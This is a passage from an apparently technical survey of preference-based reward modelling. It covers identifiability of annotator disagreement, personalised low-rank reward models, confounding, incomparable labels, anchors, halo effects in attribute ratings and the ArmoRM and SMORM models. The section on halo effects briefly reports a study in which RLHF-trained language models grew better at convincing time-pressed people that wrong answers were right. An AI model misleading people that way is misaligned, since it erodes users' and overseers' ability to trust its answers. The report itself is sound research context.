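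Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much such labels leave open. In their model, each annotator has a stable type, drawn at random from the population. Given the type, the annotator's underlying response to a pair is +1 (prefers the first answer), −1 (prefers the second) or 0 (a tie, a refusal or no view). A forced-choice form turns each 0 into a fair coin flip. Three numbers then describe the population's response to one pair:

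- $\mu$, the average response;
- $\tau$, the variance between types in their average response, which measures persistent disagreement;
- $\alpha$, the share of underlying responses that are 0.

The first answer wins with probability $(1+\mu)/2$, so anonymous choices determine $\mu$. Saravanan and colleagues prove that they determine nothing else. Any non-negative values of the other two numbers fit the choices equally well if

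$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu| \quad \text{and} \quad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

For responses A and B from the running example, 73.1% of annotators choose A, so $\mu$ is 0.46. This could happen because every annotator chooses A with probability 73.1%, because 73.1% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B, or because 46% always choose A and the other 54% have no preference and flip a fair coin. Assuming a fair coin favors forced choice, because if the coin had an unknown bias, even $\mu$ would be uncertain.

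The theorem treats each pair separately, but choices on many pairs may also fail to reveal the groups, even if every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if half the annotators have weights $w$ and the other half have weights $-w$, the two groups' choice probabilities average to exactly 50% on every pair, just as they would if every annotator were indifferent. Saravanan and colleagues cite Chidambaram and co-authors (2025) for the broader conclusion that binary choices alone generally do not identify hidden differences between annotators.

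### What a pooled score rewards

A single reward model fitted to a mixed population still scores every response. Siththaranjan and co-authors (2024) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the data, such as an annotator's expertise or aims. According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the 2024 paper shows that averaging over hidden context amounts to using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) gives this as an example of a voting rule that developers adopt unintentionally.

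The reason is visible in the Bradley–Terry fit, at least when every pair of responses is equally common and each response has its own free score. Write $s_i$ for the fitted score of response $i$, $\sigma$ for the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a score difference into a probability, and $p_{ij}$ for the share of annotators who choose $i$ over $j$. At the best fit,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

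for every response. The right-hand side is the Borda count, up to a constant factor. A higher score raises a response's predicted wins, so the fit must rank responses by their actual average share of wins. This also explains the earlier example of a misleading projection, in which the best fit put the second answer first. That answer won 64% of its comparisons on average, and the truly best answer won 60%.

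With hidden context, the ranking can depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60% of annotators are patients, who prefer a plain answer to a balanced one and a balanced one to a technical one. The other 40% are clinicians, who prefer balanced to technical and technical to plain. The plain answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The balanced answer beats the plain one only 40% of the time but always beats the technical one. Its average is therefore 70%, which gives it the highest score. Without the technical answer, the plain answer would come first.

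Pooling can also override a strong minority view. If three quarters of annotators prefer A by 1 and a quarter, who have noticed a dosing error in A, prefer B by 4, the average reward difference is 0.25 in B's favour. Yet A wins 55% of the choices, because a vote records little of how strongly the minority feels. (Adding rewards across people assumes that one unit means the same for everyone, which choices cannot establish.)

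### Linking answers to one person

Asking the same annotator about the same pair twice helps distinguish these cases. If everyone has weights of (1, 1, 1), an annotator's two answers differ half the time, as often as answers from two different people. If the population splits between faithfulness and fluency, an annotator's two answers differ only 3.5% of the time, although two randomly chosen people still disagree half the time.

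If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the two answers, coded as +1 or −1, their covariance across annotators is exactly the persistent disagreement:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 Y_2] - (\mathbb{E}[Y])^2$$

The proof conditions on the annotator's type. The two answers are then independent and have the same mean, so their product averages to the square of that mean. Averaging over types and subtracting the square of the overall mean leaves the variance between types. Equivalently, the rate at which two different people disagree exceeds the rate at which one person disagrees with herself by $\tau/2$.

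The result requires the annotator's type to stay fixed and her two answers to be independent given that type. An annotator who remembers her first answer and repeats it would violate independence and make the disagreement look more persistent than it is. The result also doesn't show why annotators differ. Someone who always picks the response on the left contributes to $\tau$ just as someone with firm values does, provided the responses stay in the same order. Saravanan and colleagues therefore don't claim that all persistent disagreement should be respected as a difference in values.

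Measuring $\tau$ for a single pair takes many labels. To estimate it within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the paper's bound requires about 3,500 repeated answers and 14,000 single ones. That bound is conservative, and a normal approximation suggests around 400 repeats if $\mu$ is already known accurately. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair. An alternative that needs far fewer labels per pair is to collect three on each of many pairs, two from one annotator and one from another, and average the gap between the two disagreement rates. This gives the average persistent disagreement across the dataset, but not its value for any particular pair.

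Repeats cannot distinguish genuine ties from noisy preferences, because $\tau$ is zero in both cases. Allowing annotators to abstain reveals $\alpha$ directly, and repeats and abstentions together determine all three numbers. Saravanan and colleagues checked this in simulations with three kinds of pair, each with a different right response to disagreement: averaging it away, personalising, or asking for more information. A rule based on anonymous choices did little better than chance, while a rule that used both repeats and abstentions reliably identified the right response. The simulated data came from the constructions in the proofs, so the results confirm the mathematics but are not evidence of how real annotators behave.

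A ranking of three responses also links several judgements by one person. Suppose half the annotators rank a faithful answer above a balanced one and a balanced one above a fluent one, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, but the balanced answer is always in the middle. Indifferent annotators would put it there only a third of the time. A difference remains even with some noise in the rankings. For example, suppose the rewards are 2, 0 and −2 for one group and −2, 0 and 2 for the other, and annotators choose a favourite and then the better of the remaining two by the usual extension of Bradley–Terry. The balanced answer then comes in the middle 77% of the time.

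Pairwise choices among three responses give three probabilities, while the six possible rankings give five independent probabilities. Two groups of unknown size, each with its own rewards for the three responses, have five unknowns: two reward differences per group and the share of annotators in the first group. Pairwise choices therefore provide too few equations, and rankings provide just enough, although this does not guarantee a unique solution. Three groups have eight unknowns, so rankings of the same three responses cannot determine them without further assumptions, such as weights that stay the same across prompts.

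Anonymity is less of an obstacle when each answer contains more information. Auriau and colleagues use matching questions, in which a respondent names the value that would make two options equally attractive. The answers identify the components of two people at once, even when nobody knows who gave which answer. Questions within one segment of each attribute's scale give two slopes in no known order, and questions that cross into the next segment show which slopes belong to the same person. The procedure requires measured attributes, noiseless answers and both people's answers to every question, conditions very different from those of ordinary preference data.

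### Counting components by their disagreements

Suppose each label identifies its annotator, and each annotator makes enough choices to determine her total reward up to an additive constant for each prompt. We can then make a table of reward differences, with one row per annotator and one column per pair of responses. If all annotators have the same weights, the rows are equal. If they differ only in how consistently they choose, the rows are multiples of each other. Neither case gives evidence of more than one component.

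When annotators weigh attributes differently, their choices can be used to infer a minimum number of components. For example, three annotators might compare pairs in which competence is equal. The first has a reward of 3 × faithfulness, the second has 3 × fluency, and the third has 2 × faithfulness + fluency. The first two rewards are not multiples of each other, so at least two components must lie behind the choices. Two are enough, because the third reward is two thirds of the first plus one third of the second. In general, if each annotator's weights form one row of a table, the smallest number of components that can explain everyone's choices is the table's rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. Attributes that all annotators weigh in the same proportion still merge, so if everyone values competence exactly half as much as faithfulness,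 the two count as one component.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use this structure to personalise reward models. The idea comes from recommender systems, where a few underlying factors can explain many users' ratings. All annotators share a small set of basis rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, which are functions of the prompt and response, and annotator $u$'s total reward is

$$r_u = w_{u1} R_1 + \dots + w_{uK} R_K$$

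In the simplest version, each basis reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a pretrained reward model's internal summary of the text. Training fits the basis and each person's $K$ weights together. For a new person, the basis stays fixed and only the $K$ weights are learned, so a handful of choices may be enough. Bose and colleagues judge the method by how well it predicts choices, and any basis that gives the right total rewards is sufficient for that.

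Sharing structure between annotators also saves data when the attributes have been measured. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) studies people who each have an ideal point in attribute space and prefer whatever lies closer to it. They all measure distance in the same unknown way. With three attributes, the distance measure has six unknowns and each ideal point has three. One person alone would need to answer at least nine questions, but ten people together need at least 36, or 3.6 each on average. This count assumes that each answer gives the exact difference between two distances. For real choices, Canal and colleagues prove guarantees of approximate recovery. The method can recover a specific distance measure partly because the attributes are known in advance, unlike in LoRe.

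### Why non-negative weights are not enough

The rotation ambiguity from the previous section remains with many annotators. Replacing the list of basis rewards $R$ with $AR$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and adjusting everyone's weights to match leaves every annotator's total reward the same. Adding annotators doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the same $A$ works for all of them. Disagreement therefore reveals the space that the components span but not the individual components.

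LoRe requires each annotator's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. The sum condition restricts $A$ to matrices whose rows each sum to one, which reduces its free entries from nine to six when there are three components. Non-negativity rules out matrices that would give any annotator a negative weight, but usually leaves a range of others.

The three annotators above show what remains. The table gives their weights under three different bases.

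| Annotator's total reward | Basis: 3 × faithfulness; 3 × fluency | Basis: 2 × faithfulness + fluency; faithfulness + 2 × fluency | Basis: 4 × faithfulness − fluency; 4 × fluency − faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × faithfulness | 1 and 0 | 2 and −1 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| 3 × fluency | 0 and 1 | −1 and 2 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 2 × faithfulness + fluency | 0.67 and 0.33 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

All three bases would be acceptable if the data contained only annotators with mixed tastes, such as the last annotator and another whose reward is faithfulness + 2 × fluency. The two annotators who each care about only one attribute rule out the middle basis, because it would give them negative weights. But they don't rule out the basis on the right, where every weight is positive and each component penalizes one attribute.

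Each annotator's total reward can be drawn as a point. The conditions on the weights require every point to lie inside the shape whose corners are the basis rewards, which is a triangle when there are three components. Annotators who care about only one component are at the corners, so no smaller triangle can contain all the points. A larger triangle would also contain them, but the annotators who care about only one component would then appear to care about a mix.

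The components become unique, apart from their order, if the researcher also assumes that each component has at least one annotator who cares about nothing else. The corners of the triangle must then be annotators' own reward functions, which rules out every larger triangle. Uniqueness also requires that no component is a weighted average of the others. When each component has such an annotator, choosing the smallest triangle that fits gives the same answer. The observed choices cannot confirm that these annotators exist, because the larger triangles predict exactly the same choices. The assumption seems doubtful for medical answers. An annotator at the fluency corner would accept any loss of accuracy, however large, for a trivial gain in fluency, and few clinicians would do that.

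The sum condition gives everyone the same total weight. How consistently someone chooses also affects the scale of their fitted rewards, so the model has to represent differences in consistency as differences in taste. Requiring non-negative weights can also increase the number of components needed. If some people like jokes and others dislike them, one component is enough when weights can be negative, but LoRe needs two, one rewarding jokes and one penalising them.

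### Prediction, interpretation and real disagreement

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) keeps LoRe's conditions on the weights and adds uncertainty about each person. An encoder reads a few of an annotator's choices and outputs a probability distribution over positions in a preference space. Each basis reward also has a distribution in this space, and it gets more weight the closer its distribution is to the annotator's. The method is mainly for people with little data, such as PRISM users, who have 5.7 conversations on average. Lee and colleagues report better predictions than LoRe and other baselines on three benchmarks.

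Each basis reward is described as a distinct preference style, such as conciseness or empathy, but the bases start at random and are trained to predict preferences well. A penalty keeps the distributions apart in the preference space, but this does not make each reward function correspond to a single attribute. The formula for the weights also never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the model can only approximate an annotator who cares about just one component.

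One part of the method breaks the rotation ambiguity by predicting less decisive choices when an annotator's weights are spread over components that disagree about a pair. For example, the annotator whose reward is 2 × faithfulness + fluency has a reward difference of 1, in any basis, for a pair that differs by +1 in faithfulness and −1 in fluency. The formula predicts that she picks the more faithful answer 62% of the time if faithfulness and fluency are separate components, but 73% of the time if her own reward function is one of the components. The data can therefore favour one basis over the other, but only through the assumption that conflict between components makes people less consistent. If that is wrong, the fit may favour the wrong basis.

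Eldagla and colleagues instead aim to interpret what annotators share and how they differ. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each annotator's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, and allows negative weights. They report only quantities that the rotation ambiguity leaves unchanged, so they claim to identify the totals and the space those totals span, but not single components.

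Their results raise a more basic doubt about whether current datasets contain enough usable disagreement. They fitted the model to 200 annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. The shared direction predicted new choices about 3 percentage points better than the pretrained reward model it started from. Removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For new annotators, adapting to five of their choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the population average. They found no reliable benefit from personalization on PRISM either.

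A method that cannot detect personal differences would also produce this result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on simulated people with known preferences. Each person's own direction predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. When they added an artificial personal preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences of this kind, but it could have missed weaker ones or ones that the text summary encodes differently. Movva and colleagues got a small gain from annotators' tastes for paragraphs or lists, which suggests that some such differences exist. However, they had already isolated the feature, which makes the problem easier than learning directions from scratch.

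The published accuracies for LoRe also need caution. Eldagla and colleagues report that the LoRe team confirmed in correspondence that a bug in the released data preparation had affected them. In a corrected run on Community Alignment, LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training choices but predicted only about 61% of new ones, around 3 points fewer than the pretrained reward model. Its components seem to have mostly memorised the training pairs, so they are unlikely to represent any annotator's values.

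### Attributes that only some annotators use

Annotators may also differ in which attributes they consider. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that these differences can make it possible to separate the attributes everyone uses from those only some people use, without scores for any of them.

Suppose all annotators care about faithfulness and competence, but some also reward length and the others also reward formatting. If a researcher replaced faithfulness with a mixed attribute, faithfulness + length, annotators who ignore length would need an additional attribute to cancel it out. A researcher looking for the description in which each annotator uses as few attributes as possible would therefore reject this one. But replacing faithfulness and competence with their sum and difference generally doesn't increase the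 number of attributes anyone uses, because annotators who used the original two would use both new ones. This method can therefore separate the pair from length and formatting, but not faithfulness from competence.

The theorem makes this general under the following assumptions, where $n$ is the number of attributes.

- Each annotator's reward is a linear function of the attributes she uses, plus independent noise.
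- The distribution of that noisy reward determines its parameters, as it does for a normal distribution.
- The texts include $n$ linearly independent combinations of attribute values.
- The annotators include $n$ linearly independent sets of weights.
- Among annotators who use the same attributes, the weights vary enough that any fixed linear relation between them has probability zero.

With probability one, the attributes that all annotators share are then identifiable up to an invertible transformation, so the method recovers the shared subspace but not the individual attributes within it.

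The proof adds two restrictions to the fitting procedure. The fitted model may not use more attributes for any annotator than she really uses, and it may not have more shared attributes than really exist. A developer would not know these numbers. The theorem also assumes that each annotator's noisy reward is observed. Under Bradley–Terry, unlimited choices by each annotator would reveal her reward differences, so a version of the theorem for choices seems plausible, but Ng and colleagues do not prove one.

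To conclude that the shared attributes are the legitimate ones, they need two further conditions. Every annotator must use every legitimate attribute, and no illegitimate attribute may influence all of them. As they point out, a spurious factor that all annotators consider would look exactly like a real preference. If every clinician tends to favour longer answers, length ends up among the shared attributes. The method can also discard a legitimate attribute that only some annotators use. If only specialists check for drug interactions, that attribute is dropped along with the quirks of individual annotators, although it may be the most important one for patients.

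Ng and colleagues' experiments test a companion theorem that uses an observed stand-in for the unwanted attribute, so it is unknown how well the version based on annotator differences works on real preference data.

### When annotators write their own questions

All these methods compare how different people judge similar responses, which is difficult when people with different aims also ask different questions. Unconfoundedness, the assumption that nothing affects both the pairs people see and their choices, then fails unless the developer can adjust for those aims. Adjustment also requires people with each aim to judge every relevant combination of attributes.

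Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. One part contains requests for assistance, with responses compared on helpfulness, and the other contains attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, with responses compared on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and co-authors had added synthetic labels showing which response would win under the other objective. Using these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt, from 50% of training examples, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. Each training set had 30,000 examples, split equally between the objectives, and the models received the objective as an input.

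They compared three architectures. The base model computes a reward from the objective and a numerical summary of the text. The two-headed model first converts the text into a representation that doesn't depend on the objective, then uses a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network trained to predict the objective from this representation, while the representation is trained to make that prediction hard. This is meant to remove information about the prompt type while keeping whatever matters for the reward.

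| Test examples and match rate in training | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched, 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| Mismatched, 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| Mismatched, 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Matched, 50% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| Matched, 100% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

When objective and prompt type always matched in training, every model predicted fewer than 55% of mismatched choices correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on matched examples was at or near its highest, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem, as in the UltraFeedback experiment. Models trained at a 50% match rate, which is the fair baseline, predicted 60% to 64% of mismatched choices correctly. Complete confounding therefore lowered accuracy on these choices by between 5 and 10 points.

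The adversarial model's architecture could not make up for missing data. The model did best on mismatched examples at every match rate from 50% to 90%, but worst at 100%, where the training data contain no choices made for helpfulness on prompts meant to elicit harm. Any prediction about such choices then depends on how the model generalises. Missing data of this kind also weakens low-rank models. If two groups of annotators judge entirely separate kinds of prompt, and nothing else links the basis rewards across them, each kind of prompt can have its own matrix $A$. "Component 1" could then represent faithfulness on one kind and fluency on the other.

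The experiment was easier than real data in one respect, because the models knew each annotator's objective, which is usually hidden in practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to annotators at random where possible. In the experiment, including just 3,000 mismatched examples among the 30,000 raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched choices by 5.4 points compared with including none.

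## Asking annotators for more than a choice

If an annotator finds answer A more faithful and answer B better written, a form with two options records only which one she picks. Developers can ask her whether the answers can be ranked, whether each one is good enough on its own, how faithful each one is, or why she made her choice. Each kind of label rules out different explanations that the choice alone leaves open.

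### Answers that annotators cannot rank

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, give annotators four options: the first response is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The last option is for pairs in which each response is better in some way that matters. This differs from a tie because fixing a typo in one of two equally good answers should be enough to make it the better one, but an annotator torn between accuracy and style would probably still be torn after the same fix.

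The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each response one utility per objective, which corresponds to a reward component with its weight already included. Let $\delta$ be the list of differences in utility between two responses. For A and B in the medical example, it is (2, −2, 1), because one point of faithfulness is worth 2. Each label has a score, and the label's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score.

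| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| A is better | ½ × sum of $\delta$ |
| B is better | −½ × sum of $\delta$ |
| Equally good | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\beta + \gamma$ × spread of $\delta$ |

The spread is the square root of the sum of the differences' squared distances from their mean. It is zero when A leads by the same amount on every objective. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily annotators use the last two labels, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive they are to conflict.

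With $\alpha$ = 0.1, $\beta$ = 0 and $\gamma$ = 0.5, 56% of annotators would call A and B incomparable. If A's total lead of 1 were spread evenly over the three components, only 23% would. In both cases, 73.1% of those who choose between the two prefer A, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The choices therefore provide information about the total, and the "incomparable" label adds information about how much the components disagree.

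The four label probabilities depend only on the sum and spread of the component differences. For example, the differences (1, 0, 0) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) both add up to 1, and in both the squared distances from the mean add up to 2/3, so each label has the same probability in either case. The labels therefore can't distinguish a winning answer that is more faithful and otherwise no different from one that is slightly less faithful but more fluent and competent.

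The same substitution works for a whole dataset. Subtracting each component from twice the average of that response's components leaves the label probabilities unchanged for every pair. The differences between A and B go from (2, −2, 1) to (−4/3, 8/3, −1/3), which reverses the winner on every component.

Drago and colleagues prove how far this ambiguity extends when each component is a weighted sum of known features of the text. If the pairs are varied enough, the total is identifiable. What else the labels determine depends on the number of objectives:

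- With two objectives, the components are identifiable except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them.
- With three or more, the components can also rotate through a continuum of alternatives. For three objectives, the lists with a given sum and spread form a circle, and the labels do not determine the position on it.

Preference labels can't distinguish stronger disagreement between components from greater sensitivity to disagreement ($\gamma$). For example, component differences of (3, −1) with $\gamma$ = 0.5 predict the same labels as (2, 0) with $\gamma$ = 1. So even with two objectives, the data may not show whether the preferred answer is worse on the second objective or equal on it.

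With $k$ features, "varied enough" requires at least $k(k+1)/2$ distinct feature differences, compared with $k$ to recover only the total reward. If each text is summarized by 4,096 numbers, the minimum is about 8.4 million differences.

The incomparable label can provide more information when the attributes have been measured and each component depends only on its own attribute. In the earlier table, where fluency and competence always moved together, weights of (2, 1 + t, 1 − t) fitted the choices for any value of t. A pair that differs by one point in both has component differences of 0, 1 + t and 1 − t, which spread further apart as t moves away from zero. Pairs that differ by one and by two points of faithfulness would determine $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the share of incomparable labels would then determine the size of t, though not its sign. Since the true value of t is zero, this would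 be enough to determine the weights, but only if the formula for the label is right.

### What survives for training

The rotations do not affect a developer who trains a language model on the recovered total, because they leave the total unchanged. Changing the weights on the recovered components is less safe. Drago and colleagues prove that moderately unequal weights still lead to a Pareto-optimal result, meaning that no available alternative is better on one true objective without being worse on another. The proof assumes that the developer has not set $\gamma$ below its true value. With two objectives, the guarantee covers all weights, though the developer may not be able to reach every trade-off.

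Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee for a hospital that wants a particular trade-off. Suppose its recovered components are the reversed ones above, and it assigns weights of ½ to faithfulness and ¼ to each of the others. In terms of the true components, the weights are 1/6 for faithfulness and 5/12 for each of the others. The hospital wanted faithfulness to count twice as much as each of the others, but it counts less than half as much.

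Fitting the model is also difficult. Drago and colleagues prove that, for two or more objectives, any model whose four labels behave as they require has a non-convex loss, so training may stop at a solution that is only locally best. Their error bound for such solutions includes a term that is proportional to the share of incomparable labels and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give an efficient way to find the globally best fit.

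All of this concerns one formula, and another could be more informative. For example, if the incomparable label depended on the largest loss on any component, it would distinguish (1, 0, 0) from (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), because only the second involves a loss. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four labels can identify only a limited number of objectives under any model. With more than three objectives, no value of $\gamma$ in their own formula both makes strong conflict lead to the incomparable label and guarantees that a response ahead on every objective is more likely to get a clear preference.

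Annotators may also choose "incomparable" for reasons other than a conflict between objectives. A clinician might choose it because she can't check a dose, and the model would still treat her answer as a conflict. Drago and colleagues illustrate their theorem in a simulated grid world, so it is not yet known whether human labels follow the formula.

### Anchors for single responses

The two fixed thresholds in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* address a different gap, the absolute level of the reward and the amount of disagreement about it. The paper assumes that judgements of a response follow a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability that the first response wins is then

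$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Comparisons therefore leave open the zero point and, as noted earlier, the common scale of the means and standard deviations.

Suppose annotators now judge whether each response is at least acceptable (a reward of 6 or more) and whether it is good (10 or more), and 93.3% say that answer A is acceptable while 30.9% say that it is good. If the judgements follow a normal distribution, their mean is 1.5 standard deviations above the first threshold and 0.5 below the second. The thresholds are 4 units apart, so one standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 9. One threshold would not be enough, because a mean of 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1 also puts 93.3% of judgements above 6.

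The numbers 6 and 10 are conventions that set the zero point and the unit. The anchors give all responses a common reference, so a hospital could apply one cut-off to answers about both dosage and diet. Comparisons alone do not justify a shared cut-off. Even with anchors, it works only if annotators mean the same thing by "acceptable" for both kinds of question.

Existing datasets seldom include people's direct answers to such questions, so for the paper's experiments the researchers scored responses with another reward model or a language-model judge and placed the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. This improved predictions on four datasets, but the absolute level then depends on the other model's scoring, and any excess weight that model gives to polish will carry over to the anchors.

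Anchors fix the total but do not divide it into components. To learn about faithfulness, a developer has to ask about faithfulness.

### What attribute ratings settle

Rating each attribute separately removes the rotation ambiguity. If one output of a model has to predict faithfulness ratings, mixing fluency into it makes the predictions worse. With unlimited data, minimizing squared error recovers each response's average rating. Regressing choices on rating differences then recovers the weights, as long as those differences span all the attributes.

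Ratings also record how much better one response is than another. Wang, Xiong and colleagues note in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) that developers often convert ratings into choices, which makes a pair of responses scored 1 and 5 look the same as a pair scored 2 and 3.

Two public datasets have supplied many of these ratings. In HelpSteer, 200 people in the United States rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, the language model GPT-4 rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave an overall score.

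The formal argument assumes that a rating measures only the attribute it is named after, which is difficult for some attributes. The documentation for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, a reward model that predicts the HelpSteer attributes, defines helpfulness as overall helpfulness to the prompt and correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors. An answer that leaves out a pertinent fact is usually less helpful too, so the two ratings overlap even if raters follow the definitions perfectly.

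### Halo effects

Raters may also let one impression influence all their ratings. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of soldiers on separate qualities were implausibly similar. Something like it may affect ratings of text, but a high correlation between ratings of different qualities does not prove it.

GPT-4's ratings of truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback have a correlation of 0.63. This may be because good models produce answers that are better on both. Alternatively, the two qualities may be unrelated, and GPT-4 may add the same general impression to both ratings. If the variance of that impression were 1.7 times the variance of each quality, the correlation would be the same. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from the ratings alone.

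Assigning the two attributes to different raters would help show why their scores are correlated. A correlation that came from one rater's passing impression would disappear when someone else scored the second attribute, while one that came from the answers would remain. The correlation would also remain if all raters mistake smooth prose for accuracy, so this test cannot rule out a shared halo effect.

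How a halo affects the weights depends on where the impression comes from. Suppose raters add a quarter of the total reward to every rating. A regression on these ratings gives weights of (1, 0.5, 0.5) instead of (2, 1, 1), and the ratios are still right. Now suppose only fluency leaks, so that

rated faithfulness = faithfulness + ½ × fluency.

The regression now gives weights of (2, 0, 1), because the faithfulness rating already contains the whole effect of fluency. The regression predicts every choice perfectly, but a developer would conclude from it that clinicians do not care about style. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not correct this error.

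Some evidence suggests that style affects judgements of fact. In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo varied the assertiveness and complexity of language models' answers, and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors annotators perceived. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and co-authors found that after RLHF, language models were better at convincing people working under time limits that wrong answers were right, but no better at the tasks. These studies used models that are now old, and they do not show how large the effect would be for clinicians who have the guideline open. Still, they suggest that raters should check facts against a source, ideally in a separate task from judging the prose.

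### ArmoRM and its labelled heads

Wang and colleagues built a reward model, ArmoRM, with 19 outputs, or heads, each trained to predict one kind of attribute rating. They froze an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted the heads as a linear regression on its internal summary of the text. A small gating network uses the prompt to assign the heads non-negative weights that sum to one. Safety can therefore count for more on a dangerous request than on a mathematics problem. The total score is the weighted sum of the head scores after an adjustment for verbosity, which Wang and colleagues found was highly correlated with most of the attributes.

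ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model built on the same Llama 3 8B architecture. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, only a model with 340 billion parameters scored higher, at 89.3. A reward model that combines labelled components into a total can therefore predict preferences well, but these scores don't show whether each component measures the quality it is named for.

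The list of heads in the model's documentation, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, is a reason for caution. It has two heads for helpfulness, one trained on HelpSteer and one on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because different judges had used different criteria, so each head predicts the helpfulness ratings of one group of raters or one language model. Other heads predict an overall score or overall quality. These scores already combine several attributes, so the weight on such a head cannot be read as the value of any one attribute.

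The gating weights have a similar problem. They come from about a million pairs, roughly a third of them from UltraFeedback. Developers turn UltraFeedback's ratings into choices by comparing either the overall scores or the averages of the four attribute ratings. If they compare averages, a regression would recover equal weights on the four attributes because averaging weights them equally. Those weights would not show how people trade truthfulness against helpfulness.

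Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, analyzed ArmoRM and Skywork, a single-score reward model, using about 695 pairs from RewardBench for each model. The pairs fell into four groups, for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. For each group, Nadaf derived a direction in the model's activations by contrasting responses. The cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, so no two were close to perpendicular. In Skywork, they ranged from 0.53 to 0.92.

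Training on separate ratings therefore did not give the four qualities clearly separate directions. A halo effect in the ratings could explain this, but so could the choice of response pairs, since a response that wins on correctness may well be more helpful too. By another measure, the qualities were more separate in ArmoRM than in Skywork. Nadaf listed the ten parts of the network that contributed most to the score for each quality. The overlap between these lists was 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM and 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork, where 1 means identical lists. But the models differ in more than their heads, so separate ratings may not be the cause.

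The study's main result concerns a different way of dividing a reward, by parts of the network. A reward model adds up the outputs of its layers before scoring them, so its score splits exactly into one contribution per part. Nadaf tested whether these contributions reflect each part's effect on the score by replacing the part's activations on the preferred response with those from the rejected one and measuring how much the score changed. In ArmoRM, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.03. An exact split can therefore fail to predict how changing one part would affect the score.

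This causal test used only one pair for each of three qualities, as Nadaf acknowledges. For aggregate analyses of ArmoRM, the software also replaces the 19 heads with their average direction, so the results do not show whether the honesty head measures honesty. A direct test would need new ratings from people who did not supply the training data. The honesty head should predict their honesty ratings better than the other heads do, particularly among answers of similar overall quality. Checking the head against general preferences would be a poor substitute, because if annotators chose an answer for its clarity, a valid honesty head could favour the other one.

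### Training the total and the attributes together

Attribute ratings from people are expensive, while choices are plentiful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, therefore train an overall head and attribute heads on one shared summary of the text. Their method, SMORM, fits the overall head to choices with the Bradley–Terry loss and the attribute heads to ratings with a squared-error loss. Unlike in ArmoRM, the summary also changes during training, so each kind of label can influence the summary that the other heads use.

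In one experiment, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a public collection of comparisons and on human ratings from HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer. They then used its scores to train a language model or to select among responses, with prompts from a different source, and judged the results with a larger reward model. SMORM did better than several alternatives, including combining the scores of separately trained overall and attribute models. The overall head did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute heads. This suggests that the ratings improved the shared summary, though the judge was itself a reward model.

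The paper also offers a theorem relating the average attribute score $r_m$ to the overall score $r_s$. It assumes, among other things, that attribute scores and preferences are positively related on the whole. The result is that

$$r_m \ge c\, r_s - \varepsilon$$

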